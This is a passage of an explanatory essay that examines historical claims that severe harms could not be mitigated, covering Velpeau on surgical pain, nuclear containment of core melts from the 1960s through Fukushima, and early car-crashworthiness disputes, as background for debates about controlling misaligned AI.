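# Past claims that severe harms could not be mitigated, how they aged, and what they imply for AI

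## What does it mean to say that a harm cannot be mitigated?

A futility claim is a statement that no available measure would appreciably reduce a given harm. The Paris surgeon Alfred Velpeau came close to making one about pain in his 1839 surgery textbook, *Nouveaux éléments de médecine opératoire*. He wrote that avoiding pain in operations was a chimera that surgeons could no longer pursue "today", and that everyone had to accept that knife and pain went together in the patient's mind. Seven years later, a surgeon in Boston operated on a patient who had breathed ether as an anesthetic.

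Doctors, engineers and officials have said similar things about much worse harms, including severe failures, which kill many people or do irreversible damage. Some of these claims proved false within decades, and others still stand. The question matters for AI because some writers hold that nobody could contain a capable misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. They conclude that AI control, the work of keeping an AI from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, is futile. Past claims of futility bear on that view only so far as they resemble it in kind and in strength.

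### Before, during and after

In the late 1960s, the American physician and road-safety official William Haddon divided a crash into three phases in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*. The pre-crash phase covers what makes a crash more likely, such as drink, burst tyres and bad roads. The crash phase covers what determines whether anyone gets hurt, and how badly, once a crash has begun. The post-crash phase covers ambulance and hospital care, which determines how many of the injured live. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) extended the scheme to burns, poisonings, drownings and disease, and renamed the phases pre-event, event and post-event.

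Suppose that a sleepy smoker drops a cigarette on a sofa, and that the event is the fire. A cigarette designed to go out before it can ignite cloth belongs to the pre-event phase and is an example of prevention, which means making a failure less likely to happen. *Prevention of Injury*, a 1980s chapter from the US National Academies, noted that such designs already existed. Once the sofa is burning, slow-burning fabric, a smoke detector and a sprinkler are all mitigation, which means reducing the harm once a failure has begun or happened. A closed door that keeps the flames in one room is containment, a type of mitigation that uses a barrier to keep the harm inside a limited space. First aid and a burns ward are mitigation after the event. Some accidents, such as falls, leave nothing to contain, but their harm can still be mitigated. Queensland Health, the Australian state's health department,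 applies Haddon's phases to falls among older people and lists soft surfaces for the landing, then personal alarms, first aid and a prompt ambulance.

A defence in depth uses several safeguards in series, so harm follows only if all of them fail. If the detector, the sprinkler and the door each failed one time in ten, independently, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But a power cut could disable a mains-wired detector and the sprinkler's pump at once. Such a correlated failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail together, would make the estimate of one in a thousand much too low.

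The line between prevention and mitigation depends on which event one picks. Most people would call a vaccine prevention. Baker and Haddon took the event in polio to be a child's contact with the virus. They put keeping children away from swimming pools in the pre-event phase and vaccination in the event phase, since the vaccine stops the virus from causing paralysis after contact. Neither usage is wrong, and two people who disagree about whether polio is "preventable" may only have picked different events.

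Separating the phases also helps show why "people will always die of accidents" does not follow from "accidents will always happen". Teret and Teret (1995), in *Injury and Injury Control*, trace part of this mistake to the word "accident". For most of history, people thought injuries happened by chance and therefore could not be predicted or, as a result, prevented. Statistics clearly show that old people as a group are at higher risk, even though nobody can predict which old woman will break her hip this winter. A measure can also work without addressing the cause of an accident. Baker and Haddon observed that airbags and good guardrails save lives whether the driver was drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, or the road was icy. Haddon blamed the persistence of American road deaths on a society that had treated them as "a medieval plague beyond our power of influence", and the later history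 of car safety is largely a test of whether he was right.

### Four grounds for saying "cannot"

A remedy can be physically or logically impossible. Baker and Haddon wrote that when a car collides with a heavy truck, the forces are especially likely to be more than the people in the car can survive. Such crashes could still be prevented, and they proposed sending trucks and cars out at different hours or by different routes. Logical limits come from impossibility results, which are mathematical proofs that no method can do a precisely stated task in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936, for instance, that no procedure can determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. A method may still give the right answer for a great many programs, because the proof only rules out one that works for all of them.

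Velpeau's claim was about present engineering. He had reviewed the methods then available, including opium, a strap tied tightly above the cut, pressure on the nerves, and the "magnetic" sleep of the mesmerists. He attributed the mesmerists' successes to stoical or deceitful patients. A claim of this sort rests on the failure of known methods, so it can be reasonable and still be overturned when someone finds a new one.

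Some claims that a harm cannot be mitigated mean that mitigation would cost too much. Barriers, stoplights and separate levels can keep pedestrians away from traffic, but Baker and Haddon complained that the apparent expense usually stopped such schemes because people ignored the losses from going without them. In the United States, those losses included 10,000 pedestrian deaths a year. Baker and Haddon also argued that "It's worth it, if it saves just one life" is untrue if the same money would save more lives elsewhere. A claim that a measure is too expensive therefore needs to weigh its cost against the losses it would prevent and the other uses of the money, and the result can change as prices fall or as somebody counts the losses properly.

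Finally, people may defeat a measure that works well in tests. American cars of the 1972 model year had a buzzer and light to remind people to fasten their seat belts. Baker and Haddon reported no substantial effect on belt use; most people found a way round the device. Some theorists also argue that people who feel safer take more risks, which offsets some or all of the protection. This idea is known as risk compensation. The National Academies' chapter rejected it for the federal car standards of the time. The chapter called the evidence that the standards had reduced deaths among car occupants overwhelming, and added that careful direct observation of behaviour had found no extra risk-taking. That conclusion does not settle the question for every safety device, and the chapter described the debate as continuing.

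Where people's behaviour is the obstacle, engineers can often find protection that doesn't depend on it. Hot tap water can badly burn a child's skin in a few seconds. Safety workers could tell parents to keep children away from the tap or to turn the water heater down to 125°F (about 52°C), but both approaches depended on parents doing so. Teret and Teret describe a better approach, which was to get manufacturers to set a safe temperature at the factory. The National Academies' chapter generalised this, ranking automatic protection as most effective, legal requirements to behave differently second, and persuasion last. Evidence that people ignore warnings therefore does little to show that other measures would fail.

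### "Impossible", "not practicable", "not guaranteed"

Claims that a harm cannot be mitigated also differ in strength. The strongest is that mitigation is *impossible*, meaning that no measure could reduce the harm, now or later. A weaker claim is that mitigation is *not practicable*, meaning that some measure could reduce the harm, but not with the money, tools or people available. The weakest is that mitigation is *not guaranteed*, meaning that measures do reduce the harm but leave some chance of it. Strictly, this last claim is not a futility claim, though people often argue from it as if it were.

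Child-proof closures on poisonous products show how much the grades differ. According to the National Academies' chapter, the closures greatly reduced fatal poisonings, but occasionally someone leaves one off and a child gets at the contents. It was therefore wrong to think such deaths could not be reduced, though it was and still is true that a closure cannot guarantee a child's safety.

For any harm, one measure that works refutes the claim that no measure reduces it. Refuting the claim that no measure is certain to stop it takes a measure that never fails, and a drop from 100 deaths a year to 20, or even to two, is no evidence of that. How much this difference matters depends on the harm. Cutting household poisonings by four-fifths would be a great success. But if one failure could do irreversible damage on a vast scale, the remaining chance of failure might be the only thing worth arguing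 about.

### Futility as an argument

The economist Albert Hirschman named the argument from futility. His lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), which grew into his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, sorted the standard objections to social reform into three theses. The futility thesis holds that reforms have no effect; in the book's words, which the blog post *Reactionary rhetoric* reproduces, they "simply fail to 'make a dent'". The perversity thesis holds that reforms produce the opposite of what the reformers wanted. The jeopardy thesis holds that a reform may succeed but endangers some earlier achievement.

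Futility means that a measure leaves the harm about the same, and perversity means that it makes the harm worse. Jeopardy allows that the measure may reduce the harm, but at the expense of something else. A measure cannot both leave a harm unchanged and make it worse, and Hirschman noticed that different critics generally make these two arguments.

The two also differ in force. The political theorist John Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, pointed out that expecting an action to have no important consequences is a much weaker reason against it than expecting it to have nasty ones. A householder has wasted her money on a smoke detector that does nothing, but she should remove one that starts fires.

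Hirschman's thesis needs some adjustment to apply to engineering. He was writing about politics, where the charge of futility is usually that the surface changes while the "deep" structures of society stay the same. The closest claim in safety work is that changes in people's behaviour will cancel out the effect of a measure. He also drew his examples from conservatives, though he conceded in the lecture that any group out of power will use the same arguments, and Dunn reports that the book also examines a matching set of progressive arguments. Dunn commented that a bias for hope is no better a way of knowing things than a bias for despair. A reader who recognises a futility thesis knows what evidence would settle it (whether H₁ fell), but does not yet know whether it is true.

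The purpose of the claim also matters. Often the hazard already exists, and the claim serves as a reason to do nothing, as in the argument that road deaths are a plague and so not worth spending money on. At other times somebody can still decide whether the hazard will exist, and the claim serves as a reason not to create it. The National Academies' chapter describes how many schools gave up trampolines after research showed a high risk of spinal cord injury, and the injury rate fell. Even if a safer trampoline was possible, the schools did not have one, and a damaged spinal cord seldom heals, which was reason enough to stop.

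People who wrongly do nothing about a hazard lose lives they could have saved, while people who wrongly decide not to create one lose its benefits, which are modest for a trampoline but not for a car. The burden of proof also differs. To answer someone who says there is no point in trying, it is enough to show one measure that helps. Someone who opposes creating the hazard can accept that the measure helps and still ask whether it helps enough, and they may only need to show that mitigation is "not guaranteed".

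### Five questions for each case

We can compare the historical cases only if we answer the same questions about each one: who made the claim and when, exactly what it covered, what changed afterwards, what result somebody measured, and how much harm remained. Velpeau's remark is a fair test of these questions because answering them is difficult even for such a short case.

*Carte-de-Visite of Velpeau by Reutlinger* (Bause, 2015) dates Velpeau's "chimera" remark to 1839, and the printed text supports that date. *Alfred Velpeau (1795-1867)* (Aron, 1993) instead dates it to 1828, as a retort to Henry Hickman's proposal that surgical patients inhale carbon dioxide. A few lines before the remark, the 1839 text mentions a "M. Hirckman" who thought a stupefying gas would make the largest operations painless, so Velpeau knew of the principle of inhaled anaesthesia and disregarded it.

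The popular version of the quotation, as on BLTC Research's *Alfred-Armand-Louis-Marie Velpeau*, ends at "chimera" and omits the word "today", which limited the claim to the surgery of 1839. Without that word, Velpeau seems to be speaking for all time. He still wanted surgeons to reduce pain by using a sharp knife and a steady hand, and by not hesitating.

The change came with ether in 1846. By 1847, Aron relates, Velpeau was telling the Academy of Sciences that the new insensibility would affect surgery, physiology and even psychology. The evidence for a measured result is weak, since Bause and Aron record a change of mind but give no count of painless operations. Even a count can mislead if there was a secular trend, a change already under way that would have continued without the measure. Deaths per thousand boats fell in the United States after new flotation standards came in, but according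 to the National Academies' chapter, nobody knew whether the standards were the reason. Some surgical pain certainly remained after ether was introduced. British surgeons took it up within weeks, according to a history from the Wood Library-Museum, but many gave it without proper preparation. Failures were common, and those patients felt as much pain as before.

A selection effect also distorts the whole record of past claims, because some cases are more likely than others to be recorded or remembered. Bause calls Velpeau's opinion "highly quoted", and people quote it because it turned out wrong. Hardly anyone collects the cases in which surgeons called something impossible and were right. A list of overturned claims, however long, therefore cannot show how often such claims fail.

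## Could a melted reactor core be contained?

American engineers designed the first commercial nuclear plants with a sealed building around the reactor to keep radioactive material in if everything else failed. In 1966 and 1967, government experts concluded that they could not be certain the building would hold if the fuel melted. This was a much weaker claim than Velpeau's about pain, since nobody had shown that containment was impossible. Regulators nonetheless turned almost entirely to preventing melts, and did not seriously consider containing one again until after an accident in 1979.

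### How a reactor melts after it has shut down

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods can stop the splitting in seconds, but the fragments of the atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. The physicist Albert Latter gave rough figures for this decay heat at a meeting with American regulators, transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing by R & D Association on Containment Concept* (1980). A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes a little over 200 just after shutdown, and about 40 a day or so later. In total, the decay heat equals about 40 hours of full power. Latter, who knew more about bombs than reactors, compared this to the energy of a little over 100 kilotons of TNT, released slowly.

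Water has to carry that heat away. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency core cooling system should flood or spray the core with more. If that fails too, the core can melt.

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes three ways experts thought a melted core could get out of the building. The molten fuel could burn through the steel pressure vessel that holds the core, then through the concrete floor and into the ground. Engineers called this the China syndrome, after the direction the fuel would be heading, although Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* explains that it would travel only until it cooled. The fuel could also fall into water and cause a steam explosion, or give off gases that exploded. The gas of most concern was hydrogen, which forms when steam reacts with the hot zirconium that encases the fuel.

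In the small early plants, experts expected the building to survive even if a melted core got through the reactor vessel. They lost that confidence as plants grew, because bigger reactors produced more decay heat and manufacturers did not enlarge the buildings in proportion, which left relatively less room for heat and pressure to spread. By the late 1960s, utilities were ordering reactors that would generate 800 to 1,100 megawatts of electricity (a plant of 1,000 makes roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat), while operating experience extended only to about 200 megawatts.

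In 1964 and 1965, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated what would happen if the core of a 1,000-megawatt plant melted and the building had a large hole in it. According to *Dilemma over Disasters*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the period, they projected significant contamination over 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres and $17 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, kept the numbers from the public. The scientists had simply assumed the hole, but the AEC's advisers soon began to worry that a meltdown itself could make one.

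### The advisers' warning and the Ergen report

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed each proposed reactor for the AEC. Its first doubts were about the pressure vessel. In *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), a letter to the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, the panel pointed out that designers of containment buildings treated a sudden rupture of the vessel as "incredible". The members agreed that a rupture was very unlikely but wanted future plants to limit the damage from one anyway. Manufacturers were annoyed. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made the vessels, believed that the possibility of a massive failure had "been reduced to zero".

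In the summer of 1966, the committee asked the builders of two large new plants, Dresden III in Illinois and Indian Point II in New York, what would happen if the core melted. General Electric's only answer was better emergency cooling. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the vessel but did not rely on it. The committee then drafted a letter urging the AEC to find ways for a reactor to withstand a melt even if emergency cooling failed, and to have them well developed within two years.

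The AEC's commissioners asked the committee not to send the letter. Seaborg feared that it would harm the industry and offered a task force instead. Some members objected because they had linked their approval of the two plants to the letter, but the committee gave way. That October it instead sent the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966), a list of research topics. In the first item, the committee still called for "vigorous" research on what large molten masses do in contact with water and steam. The committee also asked industry for designs that could cope with a broken pipe followed by a failure of emergency cooling.

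William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory led the task force. Its other members were six people from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded. Ergen warned the committee that this mix might make the report too optimistic. The AEC had wanted the report within two months but published it after a year, in October 1967, with a press release that left out the findings.

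Ergen's group concluded that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, knowledge at the time was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that existing containment buildings would hold. The fuel might get through them in a few hours to a few days. The group was satisfied with the existing emergency cooling systems and recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could cope with a melt.

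This finding was about the buildings and knowledge of 1967. A better building might have held, and the advisory committee complained that the task force had barely looked into that possibility. Later accounts overstated the finding. For example, Robert Budnitz, an official at the 1980 meeting who had not been involved in the episode, said that the experts had realised "they couldn't contain it", and so had abandoned the idea of perfect containment.

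The turn to prevention had sensible reasons. Working emergency cooling blocks all three routes out of the building, and it protects the reactor as well as the public. The AEC also did not give up on containment buildings. When General Electric suggested that better emergency cooling might justify spending less on equipment that limits the consequences of an accident, Clifford Beck of the AEC's regulatory staff disagreed because he thought plants needed both.

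But the plants had lost some of their defence in depth. A containment building is most useful if it holds when the cooling has failed, and now a cooling failure was likely to make the containment fail too. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980) later wrote that regulators before 1966 had not considered "the probably strong correlation between core melt and containment failure".

### Ninety per cent of the water went out through the break

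Public safety now depended heavily on a cooling system that nobody had tested in a real accident. The AEC was building a small reactor in Idaho to test it, called LOFT (for "loss of fluid tests"), but poor management, a redesign and tight budgets delayed it for years. In November and December 1970, researchers there ran four preliminary experiments on a model. They heated a mock core electrically, let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break that had drained the model.

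The mock core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the water followed different channels. The tests were therefore weak evidence that a real emergency cooling system would fail, but the result surprised everybody, which was better evidence that engineers could not yet predict how such a system would behave. The tests also showed how a correlated failure could happen, because a single break could both create the need for emergency cooling and stop it from working.

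In June 1971, the AEC issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat reactors could generate. Harold Price, its director of regulation, said absolute safety was impossible to guarantee, but he was confident the cooling would work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the rules "operationally vague and meaningless". Public hearings on the rules lasted 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

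LOFT finally ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978. The emergency cooling worked, and the core stayed cooler than the models had predicted. Less than four months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned down the emergency cooling. This accident led the sociologist Charles Perrow to argue that some systems are bound to have accidents.

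### The physicists and "Class 9"

Latter ran a firm called R & D Associates, which employed many former nuclear weapons scientists. After Three Mile Island, he said, these scientists would go home and assure their friends that reactors were absolutely safe, then argue over lunch about whether they believed it themselves. On 25 April 1980, he and two colleagues took their doubts to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had inherited the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.

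Regulators sorted accidents into nine classes by severity. Plants had to be able to contain those in the first eight. For Class 9, which included core melts, there was no such requirement, because regulators thought these accidents too unlikely to matter. Latter tested that reasoning with a sum. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, had put the chance of a core melt at about 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year. Latter expected reactors in the non-communist world to run for a total of about 4,500 reactor-years over the next 15 years. If each reactor-year has a 0.99995 chance of passing without a melt, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one melt is:

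1 − (0.99995)^4500 ≈ 1 − 0.80 = 0.20

So a risk that looked negligible at one plant came to about 20% for the whole industry. Latter did not rely heavily on this figure, because he doubted the estimate of 5 in 100,000. Analysts had reached that estimate by multiplying many smaller probabilities, some of them judgement calls, and they might have missed some sequences of events.

He expected the objection that engineers could keep improving reactors under the existing policy until the 20% shrank to practically nothing. Spending money on containment would then only make a zero probability "just more zero".

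Latter answered that the two probabilities deserved different degrees of trust. Scientists know the odds of a die because people have thrown dice so often, but nobody had enough experience with reactors to know how often cores melt. Engineers did have plenty of experience with containers, heat and water, so they could assume that the core had melted, then calculate and test what would follow. His colleague Hammond added that once the core has melted, nobody needs to know how the accident began, because the engineers know what material they have to deal with and which physical laws govern it. Baker and Haddon had seen the same advantage in airbags, which protect people whatever caused the crash.

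This answers the worry about overlooked accident sequences well, but it is less convincing where one cause, such as a large earthquake, might damage both the core and the building.

Latter also brought a sketch to show that at least one design was not obviously foolish. Workers would dig a shaft about 60 feet deep under the reactor, fill it with something like sand and line it with a material with a higher melting point than the fuel. The molten fuel would take perhaps a day to sink to the bottom. There the shaft would narrow from about six metres to two, spreading the fuel along a greater length of wall, and a water jacket would carry off the remaining 40 megawatts of heat. The water would circulate without pumps at about 5,000 gallons a minute. The depth would protect the pipes from explosions above. Latter guessed that adding the system to an existing plant would cost well under 10% of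 the plant's price, but admitted that he might be optimistic.

The NRC's staff quickly found weak points. Charles Kelber said that when a molten core met water, the steam pressure could rise in less than a minute to roughly twice what the building was designed for, while condensing the steam would take several minutes. Budnitz pointed out that nobody knew how much radioactive material would stay above the fuel as it sank. Kelber also warned that a safety system that came on at the wrong moment could turn a small accident into a big one.

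A safety device had already caused the kind of accident it was meant to limit. The builders of the Fermi reactor near Detroit had installed pieces of zirconium to separate and spread molten fuel in an accident. In October 1966, two of the pieces came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The harm was slight, but the accident fits Hirschman's perversity thesis, that attempts to fix a problem make it worse.

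On 7 May 1980, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said it had too little detail to judge Latter's sketch, so it addressed the general question of whether a containment could withstand a melt. It said the answer depended on the standard. If the NRC required that a melt never breach the building, no design would be good enough, since one can always imagine terrorists or an earthquake that would defeat it. But with "reasonable reliability goals", a containment that could withstand a melt "should be technically feasible". Ivan Catton, a consultant to the committee, also thought it practical. He proposed a bed of water-cooled uranium-oxide bricks, similar to one planned for a German reactor, and said it needed "very little new technology". The committee added that it had been asking for research on the problem since 1966, with little success until the previous few months.

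### What Three Mile Island showed, and what engineers built

Nobody at the briefing knew that about half the core at Three Mile Island had melted, or that some 20 tonnes of it had run down to the bottom of the pressure vessel. Cleanup crews discovered this only in the mid-1980s, once they could get instruments into the wreckage. The vessel had held, and so had the containment building, even though hydrogen had burned inside it. The gas that escaped gave the two million people living nearby an average dose far below what they receive from natural sources in a year. Budnitz did mention at the briefing that, to people's surprise, more of the radioactive material had stayed in the water, and less in the gas, than rules of thumb had suggested.

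According to the summary of Rasmussen's study, which CCNR's *Introductory Note* appears to reproduce, the containment "would fail in time" if the core melted. Three Mile Island was a clear counterexample, but only one. Its containment building was of a large, strong type. The operators also restored cooling before the fuel got through the vessel, so the accident could not show what would happen once molten fuel reached the concrete.

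After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to plan for core melts. Its *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* covered design features for core-melt accidents, and American plants later adopted written guidelines for the hours after a core is damaged. One NRC study assessed two such measures in detail. If the control rods had melted first, operators could refill the vessel with water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. If they could not get water into the vessel, they could flood the space around it to keep the debris inside.

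Much of the new hardware appeared first outside the United States. A filtered vent releases gas from a containment building before the pressure bursts it, passing the gas through gravel, sand or water that traps most of the dangerous particles. Sweden installed one at its Barsebäck plant in 1985, and several other European countries followed. In a memo attached to the 1980 letter, Kelber had predicted a political obstacle in the United States that better engineering would not remove. He believed that the gases that pass through such a filter would have no health effects, but that officials would probably refuse permission for any deliberate release.

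Core catchers took longer. A Russian-designed plant at Tianwan in China began operating with one in 2007, and the EPR, a European design, has a large chamber where molten fuel can spread out and cool under water. No accident has yet tested either design.

### Slower accidents and fewer early deaths

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report*, published in November 2012, estimated what all this had achieved at two American plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. It generally covered accidents that earlier studies had expected at least once per million reactor-years. The threshold was once per ten million if radioactive material might escape early or bypass the containment building. Most of the accidents began with an earthquake that cut off the plant's power. The analysts modelled each accident with and without the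 portable equipment and procedures that the commission had required after the attacks of September 2001, then used local weather, roads and evacuation plans to estimate people's radiation doses.

They compared the results with the worst case in a 1982 NRC study:

| | 1982 worst case | SOARCA, without the post-2001 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Release begins | containment lost after 1.5 hours | after about 3.5 to 45 hours |
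| Share of the core's iodine released | 45% | mostly 0.5–2%, 16% in one case |
| Share of the core's caesium released | 67% | mostly 0.5–2% |
| Early deaths, Peach Bottom | 92 | 0 |
| Early deaths, Surry | 45 | essentially 0 |

Early deaths, those from acute radiation injury, fall almost to zero because less material escapes and people have time to leave. With the post-2001 measures working, most of the accidents did not damage the core.

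These are calculations, and part of the improvement comes from different assumptions. The 1982 analysts assumed that the containment would fail within 90 minutes, while the later ones modelled when and how it would fail. SOARCA also does not estimate how likely operators are to get the portable equipment working in a real emergency.

The cancer results were less impressive. If one of the accidents happened without the post-2001 measures available, a person living within 10 miles would have a chance of between 5 in 100,000 and 3 in 10,000 of eventually dying from a cancer it caused. This was lower than the risk from the 1982 release, but the gap was narrower for everyone within 50 miles. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that SOARCA's cancer estimates roughly confirmed the older ones. SOARCA reported the average risk to an individual, not the total number of deaths. Even a risk as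 small as 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 deaths among a million people.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 had no containment building of the Western kind. A power surge blew the core open, and it released radioactive material for about ten days. Two workers died that night and 28 more died of radiation sickness within months. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who had been children or teenagers at the time, and 15 of these patients had died. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from about 4,000 in the most exposed groups to about 16,000 across Europe. The authorities moved some 350,000 people from their homes.

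Soviet officials also feared the China syndrome. Miners tunnelled under the reactor so that builders could put in a concrete slab with cooling pipes, much as Latter had imagined. Nobody had to turn the cooling on, because the molten fuel hardened in the rooms above.

Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, had containment buildings of the same type as Peach Bottom's. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out nearly all its power, and three cores melted. The containments leaked, and hydrogen that escaped from them exploded, blowing the roofs off the surrounding buildings. But much less radioactive material got out than at Chernobyl. UNSCEAR, the United Nations' committee on radiation, estimated that Fukushima released 6 to 20 petabecquerels (a measure of radioactivity) of caesium-137, compared with about 85 at Chernobyl. Leaky containment was still much better than none,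 though winds that blew much of the material out to sea also helped to protect people.

Nobody at Fukushima died of radiation sickness, but the Japanese government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to the accident. The evacuation was far deadlier. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and about 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during the evacuation or soon after. The prefecture has since recognised more than 2,300 deaths from the disaster's aftermath, with causes including stress and interrupted medical care, although not all of those who died had fled the radiation. SOARCA's estimates leave out such deaths because they cover only the effects of radiation.

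These accidents also allow a rough check on the figure Latter distrusted. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At 5 melts per 100,000 reactor-years, about 0.7 cores should have melted by then, but five had melted in large power plants. Fukushima's three melted cores shared a cause, but counting them as one accident still leaves three accidents, about four times as many as expected. The reactors differed in design and the numbers are small, but Latter seems to have been right not to rely on prevention alone.

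Since Fukushima, Japan has required filtered vents on similar boiling-water reactors before they restart. A 2014 European Union directive set the aim that new plants avoid large or early radioactive releases even in a severe accident. The NRC ordered American plants with containments like Fukushima's to install vents that would work during a meltdown, but decided in 2015 not to require filters. Its 2019 rule on extreme events required portable pumps and generators but left the guidelines for managing a melted core voluntary.

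The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is revising its rules wholesale under a May 2025 order from President Trump, with final versions due in November 2026. Trump also told the agency to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer. When the NRC's SOARCA study left out yearly doses below normal background levels, the estimated cancer risk fell by a factor of about 3 for the larger releases and about 100 for the smaller ones. Dropping the assumption could therefore make core melts look much less harmful, and containing them less worthwhile, without any change to the plants.

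## Could people be made to survive car crashes and shipwrecks?

In 1960, American officials and car makers tried to make the roads safer almost entirely by preventing crashes, through driver training, traffic enforcement and better roads. Most paid little attention to what a car did to the people inside once it hit something. About 36,400 people died on the roads that year, or five for every 100 million miles driven, according to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*. Over the next 14 years, the president of General Motors (GM), one of its engineers and a federal court all described limits on what a safer car could do. Some of their claims were much stronger than others, and some are still true.

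### Foolproof cars, artillery shells and a telephone pole

On 17 October 1961, GM's president, John Gordon, told the National Safety Congress in Chicago that "amateur engineers" were spreading a false idea. He said they believed that "cars could be made virtually foolproof and crashproof", that this was the only practical route to greater safety, and that the government should regulate car design. He called these views "wholly unrealistic". TIME's article on the speech, *Design*, described the ideal safe car as an eight-wheeled box with a foam-rubber lining and several feet of armour.

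Gordon was right that nobody could build a crashproof car, and nobody can now. But this is only the weak claim that safety is not guaranteed, and he used it to oppose regulations that could have saved lives without making cars crashproof. He also accused his critics of "defeatism" because they had given up on teaching drivers to avoid accidents, and each side thought the other was abandoning something that worked.

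In *Law, Traffic and Engineering Technology*, a talk from the mid-1960s, the GM safety engineer Stonex calculated that a 4,000-pound car at 60 mph carries nearly 500,000 foot-pounds of energy, about as much as a medium artillery shell. Soldiers can build trenches that withstand such a shell, but he thought no similar protection was possible in traffic. After his team ran a car into a large tree at 64 mph, he concluded that "little can be done by vehicle design modification to assure occupant security".

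This was close to a claim of impossibility, but it covered only high-energy crashes, and "assure" sets a high standard. Stonex also did not think the deaths were inevitable. GM had begun in 1958 to clear the trees and flatten the ditches beside the roads at its proving ground. Its trained drivers still ran off the road about once every 240,000 miles. At that rate they would have done so some 340 times in 80 million miles, yet none of these accidents injured anybody over that distance. Stonex wanted public roads to have the same clear margins. Harry Cheshire of the Automobile Club of Southern California asked what that would cost on Wilshire Boulevard in Los Angeles, where buildings worth millions of dollars lined the road.

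GM's lawyers made a different kind of claim, about legal duty rather than whether a safer car was possible. Erling Larsen sued the company after a head-on collision in a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair, alleging that the steering column had shot backwards into his head. In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), GM argued that it had no legal duty to make a car safer to occupy in a collision. Another appeals court had accepted a similar argument in 1966, reasoning that collisions are not what cars are for. The court in Larsen's case rejected it. *Resolution of "Crashworthiness" Design Claims* (Hoenig, 1981) explains that the judges required manufacturers to take reasonable care over crashworthiness, which means how well a car protects people in a crash, but did not require a car that was accident-proof or one that "floats on water".

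The strongest claim came from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, in *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk, A.G.* (1974). Terri Lee Dreisonstok was sitting in the front of a 1968 Volkswagen microbus, without a seat belt, when it hit a telephone pole at about 40 mph. She badly injured her ankle and thigh bone. The trial judge held Volkswagen negligent because the passenger compartment should have stayed intact at that speed. The appeals court reversed, mainly because her experts had compared the van with an ordinary Ford car instead of other vans.

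The court then added that any head-on collision at 40 mph or more "will result in severe injuries to the occupants of a vehicle". It said that "certainly in 1968" no design could have prevented this, except perhaps an "impractical and exorbitantly expensive tank-like vehicle". The first claim, that severe injury is unavoidable, has no date attached, while the second is limited to the engineering of 1968. The evidence for both was weak. The court cited government research in which the average fatal crash was as severe as hitting a barrier at 33 mph. But that average covers only crashes in which somebody died, so it does not show how many people survive at 33 or 40 mph, or how many would survive in a better car.

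Michael Hoenig had worked on Volkswagen's brief in the case. In his 1981 article, he repeated the first half of the claim as an example of a crash too violent for the car's design to matter, but left out the part about 1968. Quotations of Velpeau's remark about surgical pain similarly left out the word "today".

### The second collision

When a car hits a pole, its front crumples and it stops within a few feet. An unbelted passenger keeps moving at the original speed until she hits the dashboard or windscreen. Engineers and lawyers call this the second collision, and much of the injury depends on how abruptly it stops her. If she is moving at speed *v* and stops over a distance *d*, her average deceleration is:

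*a* = *v*² / 2*d*

Suppose the car is travelling at 40 mph (about 18 metres per second) and its front crushes by 60 centimetres. The car's average deceleration is about 27 times the acceleration of gravity, or 27 g. If the passenger then hits a hard dashboard that gives by only five centimetres, her average deceleration is more than 300 g. If a belt holds her to the seat, she slows down with the car and stops over most of those 60 centimetres. Hoenig calls this effect "ride-down".

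Other devices also add stopping distance or spread the force. In older cars, the steering column was a rigid shaft pointing at the driver's chest. A collapsible column shortens and absorbs energy when the driver hits it. An airbag gives the head and chest more distance to stop, spreads the force over a larger area and keeps the head away from the windscreen.

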